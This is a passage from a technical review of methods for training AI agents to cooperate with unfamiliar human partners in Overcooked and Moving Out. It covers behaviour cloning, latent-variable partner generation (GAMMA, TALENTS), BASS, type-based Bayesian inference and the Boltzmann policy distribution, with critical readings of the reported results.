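The simplest model comes from behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a recorded player's next action from the situation. Carroll and colleagues tried this in 2019. They recorded pairs of players in the five kitchens, recruiting them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They discarded games that ended early or had very low scores, roughly below what one person could earn alone (220 points in Cramped Room, 150 in Coordination Ring). This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen.

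For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues divided the games at random into two groups and trained a clone on each. One clone was the agent's training partner. The other, called the human proxy, took the person's place in tests, so the agent was tested with a partner it had not trained with. Both clones were small networks without memory that took hand-chosen features as input, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place.

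The agent then learned an approximate best response to the first clone, which became part of the environment. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusted the agent's policy to raise the team's reward. Training began in self-play and gradually shifted to play with the clone. The comparison agents were trained by self-play alone or by population-based training, in which agents practise with one another and altered copies of the best replace the worst.

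In 400-step games with the human proxy, the self-play and population-based agents scored much lower than they did with themselves. They struggled to match even a clone in the agent's role. The best response to the clone did better than both and came closer to the score of an agent trained with the proxy itself. A second experiment used planning instead of learning and showed that an inaccurate model can hurt performance. A planner that knew the proxy's exact policy did well, but one that relied on the other clone got stuck in loops.

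Each of sixty new people then played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The best response to the clone scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Agent type had a statistically significant effect on score ($F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<0.01$), and the best response to the clone differed significantly from both self-play ($p=0.01$) and population-based training ($p<0.01$). In some kitchens, a person and the agent together scored more than two people.

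The differences were smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people, unlike the proxy, adapt to their partner. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried its soup out by the same route, even with somebody standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The best response to the clone relied less on people adapting to it. In Coordination Ring, it took the shortest path when fetching soup but generally adapted to the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

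The agent may have benefited because its training partner resembled a person, or only because the partner was erratic. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so it leads the agent into more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues consider it unlikely that this variety explains the benefit, since population-based training was also supposed to make agents robust and did not solve the problem. But they accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance without any human data. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because none of its agents trained with a partner that was as erratic as the clone but unlike a person.

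### One clone for many people

A clone without memory that fits its data perfectly reproduces the recorded frequencies. If the players took action *a* in $N(s,a)$ of the $N(s)$ recorded visits to situation *s*, then

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}.$$

This is the pooled model from the two-object game, with the same defect. If some players in Counter Circuit always pass onions over the counter and others always carry them round, the clone switches between the two methods at random, so the agent never practises with a partner who sticks to one.

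Pooling distorts rarer habits more. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes, although tomato soup takes many extra moves. If one player in twenty is like this, the pooled clone mostly cooks with onions and occasionally picks up a tomato for no apparent reason.

There is evidence that people differ in this way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested agents with 25 people in Overcooked and found "non-trivial diversity" in their conventions. Liang and colleagues plotted recorded games with similar styles of play close together, and a cloned player's games covered only part of the area that the human games covered. Carroll and colleagues' clones also scored well below human pairs in Counter Circuit, but they did equally badly in Forced Coordination, so pooling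 may not have been the main reason.

In principle, giving the clone a memory would remove the defect, since a single policy with memory can behave exactly like a random member of a varied population. But the network would have to learn several styles of play from fifteen games, and also learn to infer from a player's first moves which style to continue. Carroll and colleagues suggested training several human models, one for each person in the data, and choosing the most likely one during play. Later methods do something similar with one network and a variable that identifies the style.

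### Generating partners from a latent variable

Liang and colleagues call their method GAMMA. They suppose that each partner has a latent (unobserved) variable *z*, a short list of numbers that summarises the partner's style, skill and speed. Two networks learn together what these numbers should mean. The encoder reads a recorded game $\tau$ and produces a probability distribution $q_\phi(z \mid \tau)$ over the values of *z* that might have generated it. The decoder takes a value of *z* and the partner's history $h_t$ so far, and gives the probability of each next action, $p_\theta(a_t \mid z, h_t)$. This arrangement is a variational autoencoder, and in its standard form training maximises

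$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi(z\mid\tau)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid z, h_t) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid \tau)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) \Big].$$

The first term rewards the pair of networks for reproducing the recorded actions, which they can do only if *z* carries useful information about the player. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes codes that are far from a standard normal distribution. This penalty should ensure that a value of *z* drawn at random from the normal distribution decodes into a plausible player, possibly one whose style lies between two recorded ones. Otherwise, the recorded games could be encoded as isolated points, and the values of *z* between them could fail to decode into sensible play.

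Training then follows the formal objective closely. Before each episode, the program draws a new *z* and keeps it until the episode ends. The decoder plays the partner, and PPO adjusts the agent to raise the average return over these draws. The normal distribution of *z*, passed through the decoder, replaces *D*. Because *z* is fixed, the partner can keep the same habits throughout the episode. The agent does not see *z*, so it must use its recurrent network to work out from the partner's behaviour what kind of partner it has.

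The recordings can come from people or from artificial agents. Artificial recordings are easy to produce in bulk, and Liang and colleagues generated 100,000 games per data set, but many of the resulting styles may not resemble any person's. They therefore use a little human data to steer the sampling. They encode the human games, average the codes to get a centre $\bar z$, and draw training partners from $\mathcal{N}(\bar z, I)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. They also fine-tune the networks on the human games. Most of what is learned about how to play thus comes from artificial games, and the human games mainly determine which region of styles to practise with.

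The steering moves the centre of the distribution but doesn't change its spread. This works if people's styles form one cluster. Suppose instead that half the players pass onions over the counter and half carry them round. If the two groups have codes on opposite sides of the space, the average falls between them, where there may be hardly any real players.

To test the method, Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through the study-recruitment website Prolific. They played 60-second games with nine kinds of agent, in random order. The games took place in Counter Circuit and a new kitchen called Multi-strategy Counter, where players can also make tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. Three of the agents trained directly with artificial partners generated by FCP (Fictitious Co-Play), MEP (Maximum Entropy Population) and CoMeDi, which looks for partners with incompatible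 conventions. Another agent was a best response to a human clone, as in the 2019 experiment.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generative model of the FCP pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Generative model of the CoMeDi pool | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of the MEP pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
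| Clone of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human play | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generative model of the MEP pool, steered by human data | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The steered model scored highest in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that it beat the most competitive earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but their final scores show smaller leads. The best earlier methods were the MEP pool in Counter Circuit, which the steered model beat by 20%, and the plain human clone from 2019 in Multi-strategy Counter, which it beat by 9%. The 9% lead was not statistically significant ($p=0.43$).

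Steering the model with human recordings raised its score over the same model without steering by 10 points in Counter Circuit, nearly three standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, and by 5 points in Multi-strategy Counter, little more than one standard error. So a few dozen human games added something to a good artificial pool, but the model achieved most of its score without them. Human games alone gave mixed results. Replacing the clone with a generative model of the same recordings raised the score in Counter Circuit and seems to have lowered it in Multi-strategy Counter, probably because there was too little data for the generative model, which needs more than the clone.

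These scores also help show whether a partner's realism matters, or only variety among partners. In Counter Circuit, the agent that practised with the MEP pool, which contained no human behaviour, easily beat the best response to the human clone. In Multi-strategy Counter, which allows a wider choice of strategies, the best response to the clone scored 21 points more. Realism seems to matter more where a pool of artificial partners is more likely to miss what people do, though two kitchens are weak evidence for a general rule.

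### Identifying the partner's cluster during play

An agent trained by GAMMA must discover for itself that partners come in types. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes the types explicit. Its system, TALENTS, also begins with a variational autoencoder, which compresses a player's last 50 actions into a code and uses it to predict the next 50. A clustering algorithm then groups the codes, with the number of clusters chosen to make them compact and well separated (11 in one kitchen). For each training episode, the program picks a cluster and generates a partner from it. The agent receives the cluster's label and learns which actions to favour with that type.

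A real partner has no label, so the agent has to infer one. It could run the partner's moves through the encoder, but people's moves may differ from anything in the training data, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a fuller account of TALENTS, warns that the codes may then be unreliable. Liang and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave their agent the partner's *z*. The agent learned faster at first but then got worse, because it came to depend too closely on the encoder.

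TALENTS instead tests each cluster by its predictions. Each of the *K* clusters has a weight $w_c$, initially $1/K$. When the partner takes action $a^j$ after the agent observes *o*, the weights change in two steps:

$$\tilde w_c = \frac{w_c\, p_\theta(a^j \mid z_c, o)^{\eta}}{\sum_l w_l\, p_\theta(a^j \mid z_l, o)^{\eta}}, \qquad w_c' = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The agent then acts as it learned to act with the cluster with the largest weight. If $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the update is Bayes' rule, which an agent should use when its partner's type never changes. The second step, called fixed share, allows for partners who change. It takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among all the clusters, so that any cluster can later regain the largest weight.

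Suppose there are two clusters, and each action has probability 0.8 under the right one and 0.4 under the other. After 20 actions of the first type, Bayes' rule gives odds of about a million to one. If the partner then changes strategy, the agent needs 21 actions of the second type before it switches clusters. With fixed share, at the settings in the fuller TALENTS paper ($\eta = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.4$), it needs two. But the agent is then never confident. In this example, the leading cluster's weight never rises above about 0.55, so two uncharacteristic actions from a partner who has not changed strategy would also make the agent switch. When the researchers replaced an artificial partner with a different one halfway through a game, the version without fixed share did not detect the change, and its score in the second half suffered.

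The fuller paper also cites a mathematical guarantee for fixed share, which limits how much worse the agent's predictions are than those of the best sequence of clusters. The paper says that, with a new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than the response to the most similar strategy from training. The guarantee is weaker than this claim, because good predictions lead to good teamwork only if partners who act alike also need similar responses. Ghosh and colleagues had to make a similar assumption to prove their bound for AdaptPool.

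In the human study, 119 people played three four-minute games of a more complicated version of Overcooked, one with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with a best response to the whole training pool. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either alternative (overall effect $F(2,166)=5.76$, $p=0.003$). People also rated TALENTS higher than the best-response agent on fluency and trust. In simulation, TALENTS did worse than the best-response agent in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where each player has a fixed job and there is less to gain by adapting.

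The data for TALENTS came from games between artificial agents, not recordings of people. Some of these agents had extra rewards for jobs such as washing plates, and the GAMMA agent in the study had no human steering either. The result therefore supports a way of representing *D* and adapting to its members, whatever the source of the data. The fuller paper notes that human games could replace the artificial ones, but also that the agent can only generalise to partners who behave like those in the data, so the choice of source matters.

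### Moving Out

The benchmark of Kang and colleagues relies much more heavily on recordings of people. Two players move stars, polygons and circles into a goal region in a two-dimensional world with realistic physics. One player can carry a small object, a medium one moves better with two, and a large one requires both. Some of the twelve maps have passages so narrow that one player must hand objects to the other, some leave it unclear when to help, and others require the players to turn a large object together to get it round corners. Each player chooses a distance, an angle and whether to grip, rather than one of six actions as in Overcooked, so two people who follow the same plan may still move quite differently.

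Kang and colleagues recruited 36 college students to play in 18 pairs. After ten minutes of practice, each pair had 50 minutes to play every map six times, swapping characters halfway. Some pairs did not finish, and the researchers removed games with very poor performance. That left recordings of both players in over 1,000 games. By several measures, these games were more varied than recordings of four experts or of trained agents. For example, the average difference between two recorded paths was 7.0 for the students, 4.6 for the experts and 4.4 for the agents.

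The main test measures whether an agent can cooperate with people it has no recordings of. Kang and colleagues split the data by participant, so that nobody appears in both halves. They train one model on each half and pair the two. Each model is therefore trained on many games on the same maps, but none played by the people its partner imitates. Splitting by game would have been easier, but the same person's habits could then appear in both halves.

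The strongest of the standard methods was a diffusion policy, a form of behaviour cloning that starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of actions. Because different random numbers can produce different sequences, it can imitate both players who go left and players who go right without averaging them into one who walks into the wall between. The researchers' own method, BASS (Behavior Augmentation, Simulation, and Selection), builds on this policy in three ways.

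First, BASS creates extra training data from the recordings. It adds small random shifts to the partner's position to imitate unsteady movement. It also recombines games by finding stretches of play from two recordings in which one player, say Ann, starts in nearly the same position in both and ends in nearly the same position in both. Her partner behaved differently in the two recordings, but either behaviour worked with what Ann was doing, so BASS swaps the partner's stretches to make two new games. Over 99% of the recombined games were physically possible. Requiring a match at only one end made the data slightly more varied, but the resulting agent was worse than one trained without recombination.

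Second, BASS learns to predict what happens next. One network compresses the current state into a short code. Another predicts the next state's code from the current code, the agent's intended action and a guess at the partner's action. A third reconstructs the scene from the predicted code. To guess the partner's action, BASS can apply the agent's own policy from the partner's position, which assumes that the partner behaves like the agent. Carroll and colleagues blamed the failures of self-play on this assumption, but it is more plausible here because the agent's policy imitates people.

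Third, BASS compares four candidate actions ten times a second, each paired with a guess at the partner's action. It predicts the outcome of each pair and chooses the action whose predicted outcome leaves the objects closest to the goal. When Kang and colleagues replaced the guesses about the partner with random actions, task completion fell from 0.50 to 0.40.

Task completion is the proportion of objects delivered, with medium and large objects counting double. The table also includes two simpler kinds of cloning network and MAPPO, a reinforcement-learning method that used no recordings.

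| Method | Partner from the same half of the data | Partner from the other half | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.213 | 0.143 | – |
| Recurrent network | 0.237 | 0.164 | – |
| MAPPO | 0.193 | 0.164 | – |
| Diffusion policy | 0.323 | 0.256 | 0.386 |
| BASS | 0.350 | 0.301 | 0.651 |

Every method did worse with a partner from the other half. The diffusion policy lost 21% of its score and BASS lost 14%. BASS and the diffusion policy differ by less than two standard errors in each of the first two columns. These differences are also hard to interpret because each method played with a partner trained by the same method, so a higher score for BASS may come from a better agent or a better partner.

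The results with people are clearer. Thirty-two volunteers played all twelve maps with both BASS and the diffusion policy, controlling each of the two characters in turn, with up to 50 seconds per map. BASS completed 0.651 of the task and the diffusion policy 0.386, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.05. Players spent less time holding a heavy object and waiting for help when their partner was BASS, and they rated it as more helpful. BASS also made fewer of the mistakes that people complained about. For example, the rate of keeping hold of an object that should have been handed over was 0.80 for the diffusion policy and 0.34 for BASS.

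Both methods did better with people than with clones that imitate people, and the advantage of BASS grew from 0.045 with clones to 0.265 with people. A likely reason is that people, unlike clones, can compensate for a clumsy partner. The tests with clones badly underestimated how much BASS would help, so their scores should not be read as forecasts of performance with people.

In further tests with familiar partners, Kang and colleagues removed parts of BASS one at a time. The diffusion policy alone scored 0.38. Adding only the extra data raised this to 0.40, adding only the prediction and selection of actions raised it to 0.47, and adding both raised it to 0.50. The standard errors are 0.06 or more, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, most of the gain seems to have come from looking ahead, which would help an agent with almost any partner, and comparatively little from estimating *D*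 better with more varied partners in the training data.

Comparing BASS with CoMeDi on two maps tests the value of recordings more directly, since CoMeDi generates its partners without them. On the first map, where players must hand objects through a gap, CoMeDi completed 0.63 of the task with familiar partners and 0.38 with clones of unfamiliar people, while BASS completed 0.79 and 0.71. On the last map, where players carry a large object through a series of narrow openings, CoMeDi's score fell from 0.47 to 0.26 and BASS's from 0.60 to 0.39.

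Kang and colleagues attribute the gap to how reinforcement learning works in a continuous world, where agents learned reliably only with frequent small rewards for progress. These rewards push all the agents towards the same way of moving. CoMeDi's partners may differ in whether they go left or right, but they handle the object almost identically. This is good evidence that recordings are valuable where fine movement matters. However, it covers only two maps, and the test partners were also built from human recordings, which may favour a method trained on the same kind of data. In Overcooked, where movement is simple, CoMeDi's designers found that people scored more with it than with an expert human partner.

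### What the recordings leave out

Recombination puts stretches of recorded play into new contexts, but each stretch is still one that some participant played. If none of the 36 students ever pushed an object backwards through a gap, swapping will not produce a partner who does.

Generated partners can go somewhat further by blending styles, but the blends still depend on the styles in the training data. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the CoMeDi pool for Multi-strategy Counter never learned to use tomatoes, because an onion cook and a tomato cook can spoil each other's soup beyond repair, and CoMeDi avoids partners who do that. The generative model trained on this pool did not produce tomato cooks either. The agent based on it scored 35 with people, while the agents based on the other two pools scored 65 and 88. These methods can adjust the weights $\psi$ on a set of partners $\Pi$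 and fill small gaps in $\Pi$, but they cannot add a strategy that is unlike anything in the data.

Recombination can also produce partners unlike anyone in the population. Take the two-object game with its A-pickers and B-pickers, and suppose the agent picks B in both rounds of every recorded game. The agent's behaviour then matches across all the recordings, so the program can swap the partner's second round between an A-picker's game and a B-picker's. This creates a partner who picks A and then B, which nobody in the population does. If the program swapped every second round at random, the data would look as if people chose independently in each round. This did little harm to BASS, because its policy uses only the last two observations and could not have learned a partner's habits over a whole game. For an agent with a longer memory, the swaps would weaken the patterns that make memory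 useful.

Filtering the data leaves another gap. Carroll and colleagues discarded the games of very weak pairs, and Kang and colleagues discarded games with poor performance. This was reasonable, since a clone of someone confused by the controls makes a bad training partner. But people who struggle are part of *D* too, and they may need a helpful partner most. Recruitment also leaves people out. The participants in Moving Out were students, and 83% of those in the GAMMA study were 37 or younger, so an agent for elderly householders would need other recordings. Ahmad and colleagues object that such data is expensive to collect and that agents built on it struggle to generalise beyond it.

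The recordings in Overcooked and Moving Out also show people playing with other people, and people may play differently with an agent. An Overcooked agent can act ten times a second, while people manage three or four actions, so TALENTS had to slow its agents down for the human study. An agent at full speed would put people in situations that no human pair had been in. People may also be less patient with a machine, or trust it less with a difficult job, and a recording of two students cannot show whether they would.

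A 2019 result suggests that this problem makes human models less accurate but still useful. Carroll and colleagues checked how well their models predicted what people did in games with the artificial agents. The clones of human pairs were much better predictors than the self-play agents, but they predicted real people much less accurately than the human proxy. Carroll and colleagues propose periodically collecting new recordings of people with the current agent and retraining the human model on them. Each round would correct the model where the last agent had led people into unfamiliar situations, but it would also produce a new agent, to which people might respond differently again.

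## Deriving a prior from a theory of human choice and updating it during play

A theory of how people choose could break this cycle. If people mostly pursue the goal of a task and depart from it in regular ways, a designer can calculate how they will probably behave in a kitchen that nobody has played in yet. This calculation supplies a prior, a first estimate of *D*. The agent then narrows it down using the partner's actions during play, so the data it still needs is mainly about that partner.

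### Lists of types

John Harsanyi introduced types to game theory in 1967, to analyse games in which players have private information. A type fixes what a player wants and how the player acts. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, built a method for working with strangers on this idea. The designer gives the agent a list of types, each a program that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for every possible next action. The agent starts with a prior probability $P(\theta)$ for each type $\theta$. After the history $h_t$, its belief in that type is

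$$\Pr(\theta \mid h_t) = \frac{P(\theta)\prod_{u<t}\pi_\theta(a^j_u \mid h_u)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\prod_{u<t}\pi_{\theta'}(a^j_u \mid h_u)} .$$

This rule extends the one from the two-object game to types with a memory, so a type on the list can represent a person who learns, holds grudges or reasons about the agent. The agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff under its beliefs, taking into account what the action would reveal.

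Visitors to a public science exhibition played repeated games against this method and against alternative algorithms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the method led people into mutual cooperation. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, it won significantly more often than the visitors did. The results are evidence that the agent can quickly infer how people play, but only indirect evidence that it would be a good teammate, because neither game has a shared reward.

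*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) examines when the beliefs are right. If the partner keeps one type throughout, and the agent has that type on its list with a nonzero initial probability, the agent's predictions eventually become as accurate as if it knew the type. This result extends a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer (1993). The agent may still never find out which type it faces, because two types can behave identically in every situation that arises. If the partner switches between types, the rule can break down completely. When an A-picker turns into a B-picker, its choices taken together are impossible under both types, so every belief falls to zero. The fixed-share step in TALENTS avoids this.

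The prior can affect payoffs long after the agent has identified its partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues tested ten ways of setting the prior in 78 two-player games. The agent had a list of ten types that included the true one, and it often identified the true type within three to five rounds. The prior still affected payoffs thousands of rounds later, because different priors led to different opening moves and the other player adapted to those moves. In the two-object game, an agent with a wrong prior loses 0.4 points and nothing further, because its partners ignore what it does.

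### When the true type is missing

Suppose an agent in the two-object game has two types on its list, people who pick A 90% of the time and people who pick A 60% of the time, and considers them equally likely. The actual partner picks A only 30% of the time. After ten rounds with three A's and seven B's, the odds in favour of the 60% type are

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.9}\right)^3\left(\frac{0.4}{0.1}\right)^7 \approx 4{,}850 .$$

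The agent is more than 99.9% sure of a type that is wrong. It keeps picking B, which is the best choice with either type on its list, and scores 0.3 per round when picking A would score 0.7. More data only makes it more certain. Albrecht and colleagues describe beliefs of this kind as "no measure of truth", because the agent compares the types on its list only with one another and never with the possibility that all are wrong.

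An agent can still succeed when its list of possible partner types is wrong. In one example, the agent has to choose the same action as a partner who alternates left, right, left, right. The agent's list contains "always right" and "left, right, right". Both types are wrong, but both correctly predict the partner's second move, so the agent matches that move and completes the task. If its only type is "right, left, right, left", it chooses the opposite action to the partner's at every step and never succeeds.

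An agent can test during play whether a hypothesised type is correct. In Albrecht and colleagues' method, the agent generates the actions that the type would have chosen in the same situations, then scores the real and generated sequences by how well they fit the type. It estimates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if the type were correct. If this would happen very rarely, the agent rejects the type and falls back on a cautious default or a model learned from scratch. The agent can infer from a rejection that its list of types is inadequate, but not which types to add.

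### From trajectories to policies

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, do away with the list. Their prior covers every memoryless policy, and a formula gives each one its weight. The formula adapts a standard model called Boltzmann rationality, in which people usually choose well and make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. In its usual form, the model gives a whole trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions the probability

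$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\Big\{\beta \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big\},$$

where *R* is the person's reward. At $\beta = 0$ every trajectory is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to perfect play.

Laidlaw and Dragan show the weakness of this model with somebody who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. Anyone watching would expect route A on the fifth day. Leaving discounting aside, however, the model gives a week of routes $r_1,\ldots,r_5$ the probability

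$$p(r_1,\ldots,r_5) \propto \exp\Big\{\beta\sum_{d=1}^{5}R(r_d)\Big\} = \prod_{d=1}^{5} e^{\beta R(r_d)} .$$

The probability is a product with one factor per day. To predict the fifth day from the first four, we divide the probability of all five days by the probability of the first four. The first four factors cancel, leaving $e^{\beta R(r_5)}$ divided by its sum over the three routes. This is the same prediction the model made for the first day, so the model treats each deviation from the best route as independent of earlier ones. In longer tasks, too, the trajectory distribution is identical to that of a single memoryless policy, the maximum-entropy policy, so the next action depends only on the current state.

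Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to policies instead:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\{\beta J(\pi)\},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return. A person is a draw from this distribution and keeps the same policy, so each observed action changes the weights:

$$p(\pi \mid h_t) \propto p(\pi)\prod_{u<t}\pi(a_u \mid s_u), \qquad p(a_t \mid h_t) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(\pi \mid h_t)\, d\pi .$$

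The same unknown $\pi$ appears in every factor here, so nothing cancels. A person who took route A on Monday probably has a policy that favours route A, and they follow the same policy on Tuesday.

The formula also needs a base distribution, which says how common each policy would be if rewards played no part. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, with a parameter $\alpha$. A low $\alpha$ describes people who nearly always do the same thing in the same situation, and a high one describes people who vary. They set $\alpha = 0.2$. For a numerical version of the walk to work, suppose that always taking B has a weight $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as high as always taking A or always taking C. Choose $\beta$ in the trajectory model so that both models agree on the first day. Their predictions are then:

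| Days on which the person took A | Trajectory model: A next | Policy model: A next | Policy model: B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

### Approximating the distribution

In a kitchen with thousands of states, a policy is a list of thousands of probability distributions, and nobody can compute the weights directly. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate them with a neural network $f_\theta(s,z)$ that works much like GAMMA's decoder. Each latent vector *z*, drawn from a standard normal distribution, gives a different policy, and together they form a distribution $q_\theta$ over policies. GAMMA learns its network from recordings, but this one learns from the reward. Making $q_\theta$ as close as possible to the target distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, amounts to maximising

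$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim q_\theta}[\beta J(\pi)] + \mathcal{H}(q_\theta).$$

The first term favours policies that do well. The second is the entropy of the distribution, which favours a wide variety of policies, because without it every *z* would produce the same high-performing policy.

Reinforcement learning can raise the first term, but the entropy of a distribution over policies is too hard even to calculate. Laidlaw and Dragan get round this by noting that the entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence between $q_\theta$ and the base distribution $p_{\text{base}}$. They estimate that divergence with a second network, a discriminator, which gives each policy a score $d(\pi)$. Training pushes the scores up for policies from $q_\theta$ and down for policies from the base distribution, by minimising

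$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[\log(1+e^{-d(\pi)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}\big[\log(1+e^{d(\pi)})\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero for each policy gives $d(\pi) = \log\big(q_\theta(\pi)/p_{\text{base}}(\pi)\big)$, whose average over $q_\theta$ is the KL divergence. The policy network can therefore maximise $\mathbb{E}[\beta J(\pi) - d(\pi)]$, which rewards policies for cooking well and penalises them for being easy to distinguish from random ones. In practice, the discriminator receives only ten states and the actions the policy takes in them, because with more it distinguished the policies too easily and training became unstable.

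To predict a person's next action, the agent has to work out which values of *z* fit the actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan try two methods. The explicit method keeps a mean and a spread for each of the 1,000 numbers in *z* and updates them after every action. It is slow, and it cannot represent the belief that a partner is one of two quite different kinds of cook. The implicit method draws 50,000 policies from the distribution, has each play one game, and trains a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) to predict the next action from everything earlier in the game. To predict these simulated cooks well, the network must learn to infer their habits, though it never explicitly estimates *z*.

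### Predicting people in Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' 2019 recordings from three kitchens, Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. At each moment the model took one person's game so far as input and gave probabilities for the next action. Neither Boltzmann rationality nor a policy trained by self-play did better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution with the transformer did nearly as well as a behaviour clone trained on other people's games, while the explicit method did worse.

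Most of the recorded actions behind these figures are "stay", in which the player does nothing, so a model can score well just by expecting people to stand still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" actions in an appendix, Boltzmann rationality looked better than before, though still worse than the clone and the policy distribution. The policy distribution predicted the right action slightly less often than the clone. The ranking therefore stays the same, but "no better than random" overstates how badly Boltzmann rationality predicts people's actions when they aren't standing still.

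In the appendix, the researchers also test whether the reward contributes anything, by training a transformer on policies drawn from the base distribution, ignoring reward. It seemed to rival the clone when all actions were included, but predicted poorly without the "stay" actions. Much of the predictive power therefore comes from the theory of what people are trying to do, and watching a person for three minutes is not enough by itself.

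### An agent with memory gains little

Laidlaw and Dragan then trained agents to cooperate with partners drawn from the distribution, one new partner per game, and tested them with a human proxy cloned from separate recordings. These agents did consistently better than agents trained with Boltzmann-rational partners. They approached the performance of the best response to a clone, which needs human data, but did not always match it, for example in Forced Coordination.

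Letting the agent remember its partner's actions made little difference, although it should have helped, since a partner drawn from this distribution has fixed habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that the cause may be that agents with memory are hard to train, not that there is nothing to adapt to. Their experience supports this, since training such an agent directly did not work well. They instead gave it the internal state of a network already trained to predict partners, and doubled the number of training rounds.

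Another possible explanation is that the test partner, the human proxy, is a memoryless clone of many people, so it does not keep to any one person's habits. An agent with memory could still have learned how this proxy differs from the other partners in the distribution, but it could not have benefited from the consistency that motivated the model. Laidlaw and Dragan did not test with real people, which would have been a fairer test of memory.

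### Known rewards and near-optimal people

The main objection to this approach is that it assumes the designer knows what people want and that people are fairly good at getting it. The exponential gives almost no weight to policies with a low return, so the prior nearly excludes a confused beginner or a player who cares about something other than soup. When paired with such a player, the agent will settle on the competent soup-making policy that best fits the player's behaviour and may become confident in it, as an agent with the wrong list of types would.

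Laidlaw and Dragan reply that the objective of many useful tasks is obvious in advance. Where it is not, they say, the designer can infer a simple reward from a little data, possibly collected in a different environment. They warn that a reward model that is too flexible would need as much data as imitation. They accept that their model of human choice may fail for very poor players, but cite their results as evidence that people are generally close enough to optimal. That evidence comes from Carroll and colleagues' recordings, which leave out the games with very low scores.

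They also treat the two cooks as one player who controls both bodies, and both cooks use the same *z* throughout a game. This is open to question because the prior then describes people whose partners share their habits exactly, and a stranger's habits would differ.

*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) begins in a similar way but then separates the two players. A person's sensible behaviour depends on what the robot will do, which the designer is still trying to work out. The method therefore first calculates how valuable each joint action would be if the person controlled the robot and saw what it sees. It then removes that control and models the person as choosing actions with probabilities that rise with these values. The paper also relaxes the assumption of a known reward by repeating the procedure for several candidate rewards. In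 its example, a robot and a person repair two broken devices, and the person may prefer to start with the left or the right one. The robot gives each preference a probability of one half and computes a best response to the mixture. This works if the true preference is among the candidates.

### Partners with hidden rewards

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues use a much larger set of candidates. In their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), the agent maximises the task reward while the partner maximises a reward of its own that the agent cannot see. They prove that any memoryless partner policy is in equilibrium with some agent policy under some hidden reward, meaning that neither player could gain by changing alone. A hidden reward of zero everywhere already satisfies this for every policy, because it makes the partner indifferent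 between them. Hidden rewards can thus represent any fixed habit, but the proof is no reason to expect randomly chosen rewards to produce human habits.

That depends on how the designer chooses the rewards. Yu and colleagues list events that a cook might like or dislike, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and give each event a random weight. They train a partner and an agent together for each set of weights, then keep the partners whose games differ most in how often each event occurs. The final pool contains 18 of these biased partners and 18 that pursue the ordinary reward. The agent then trains with the whole pool.

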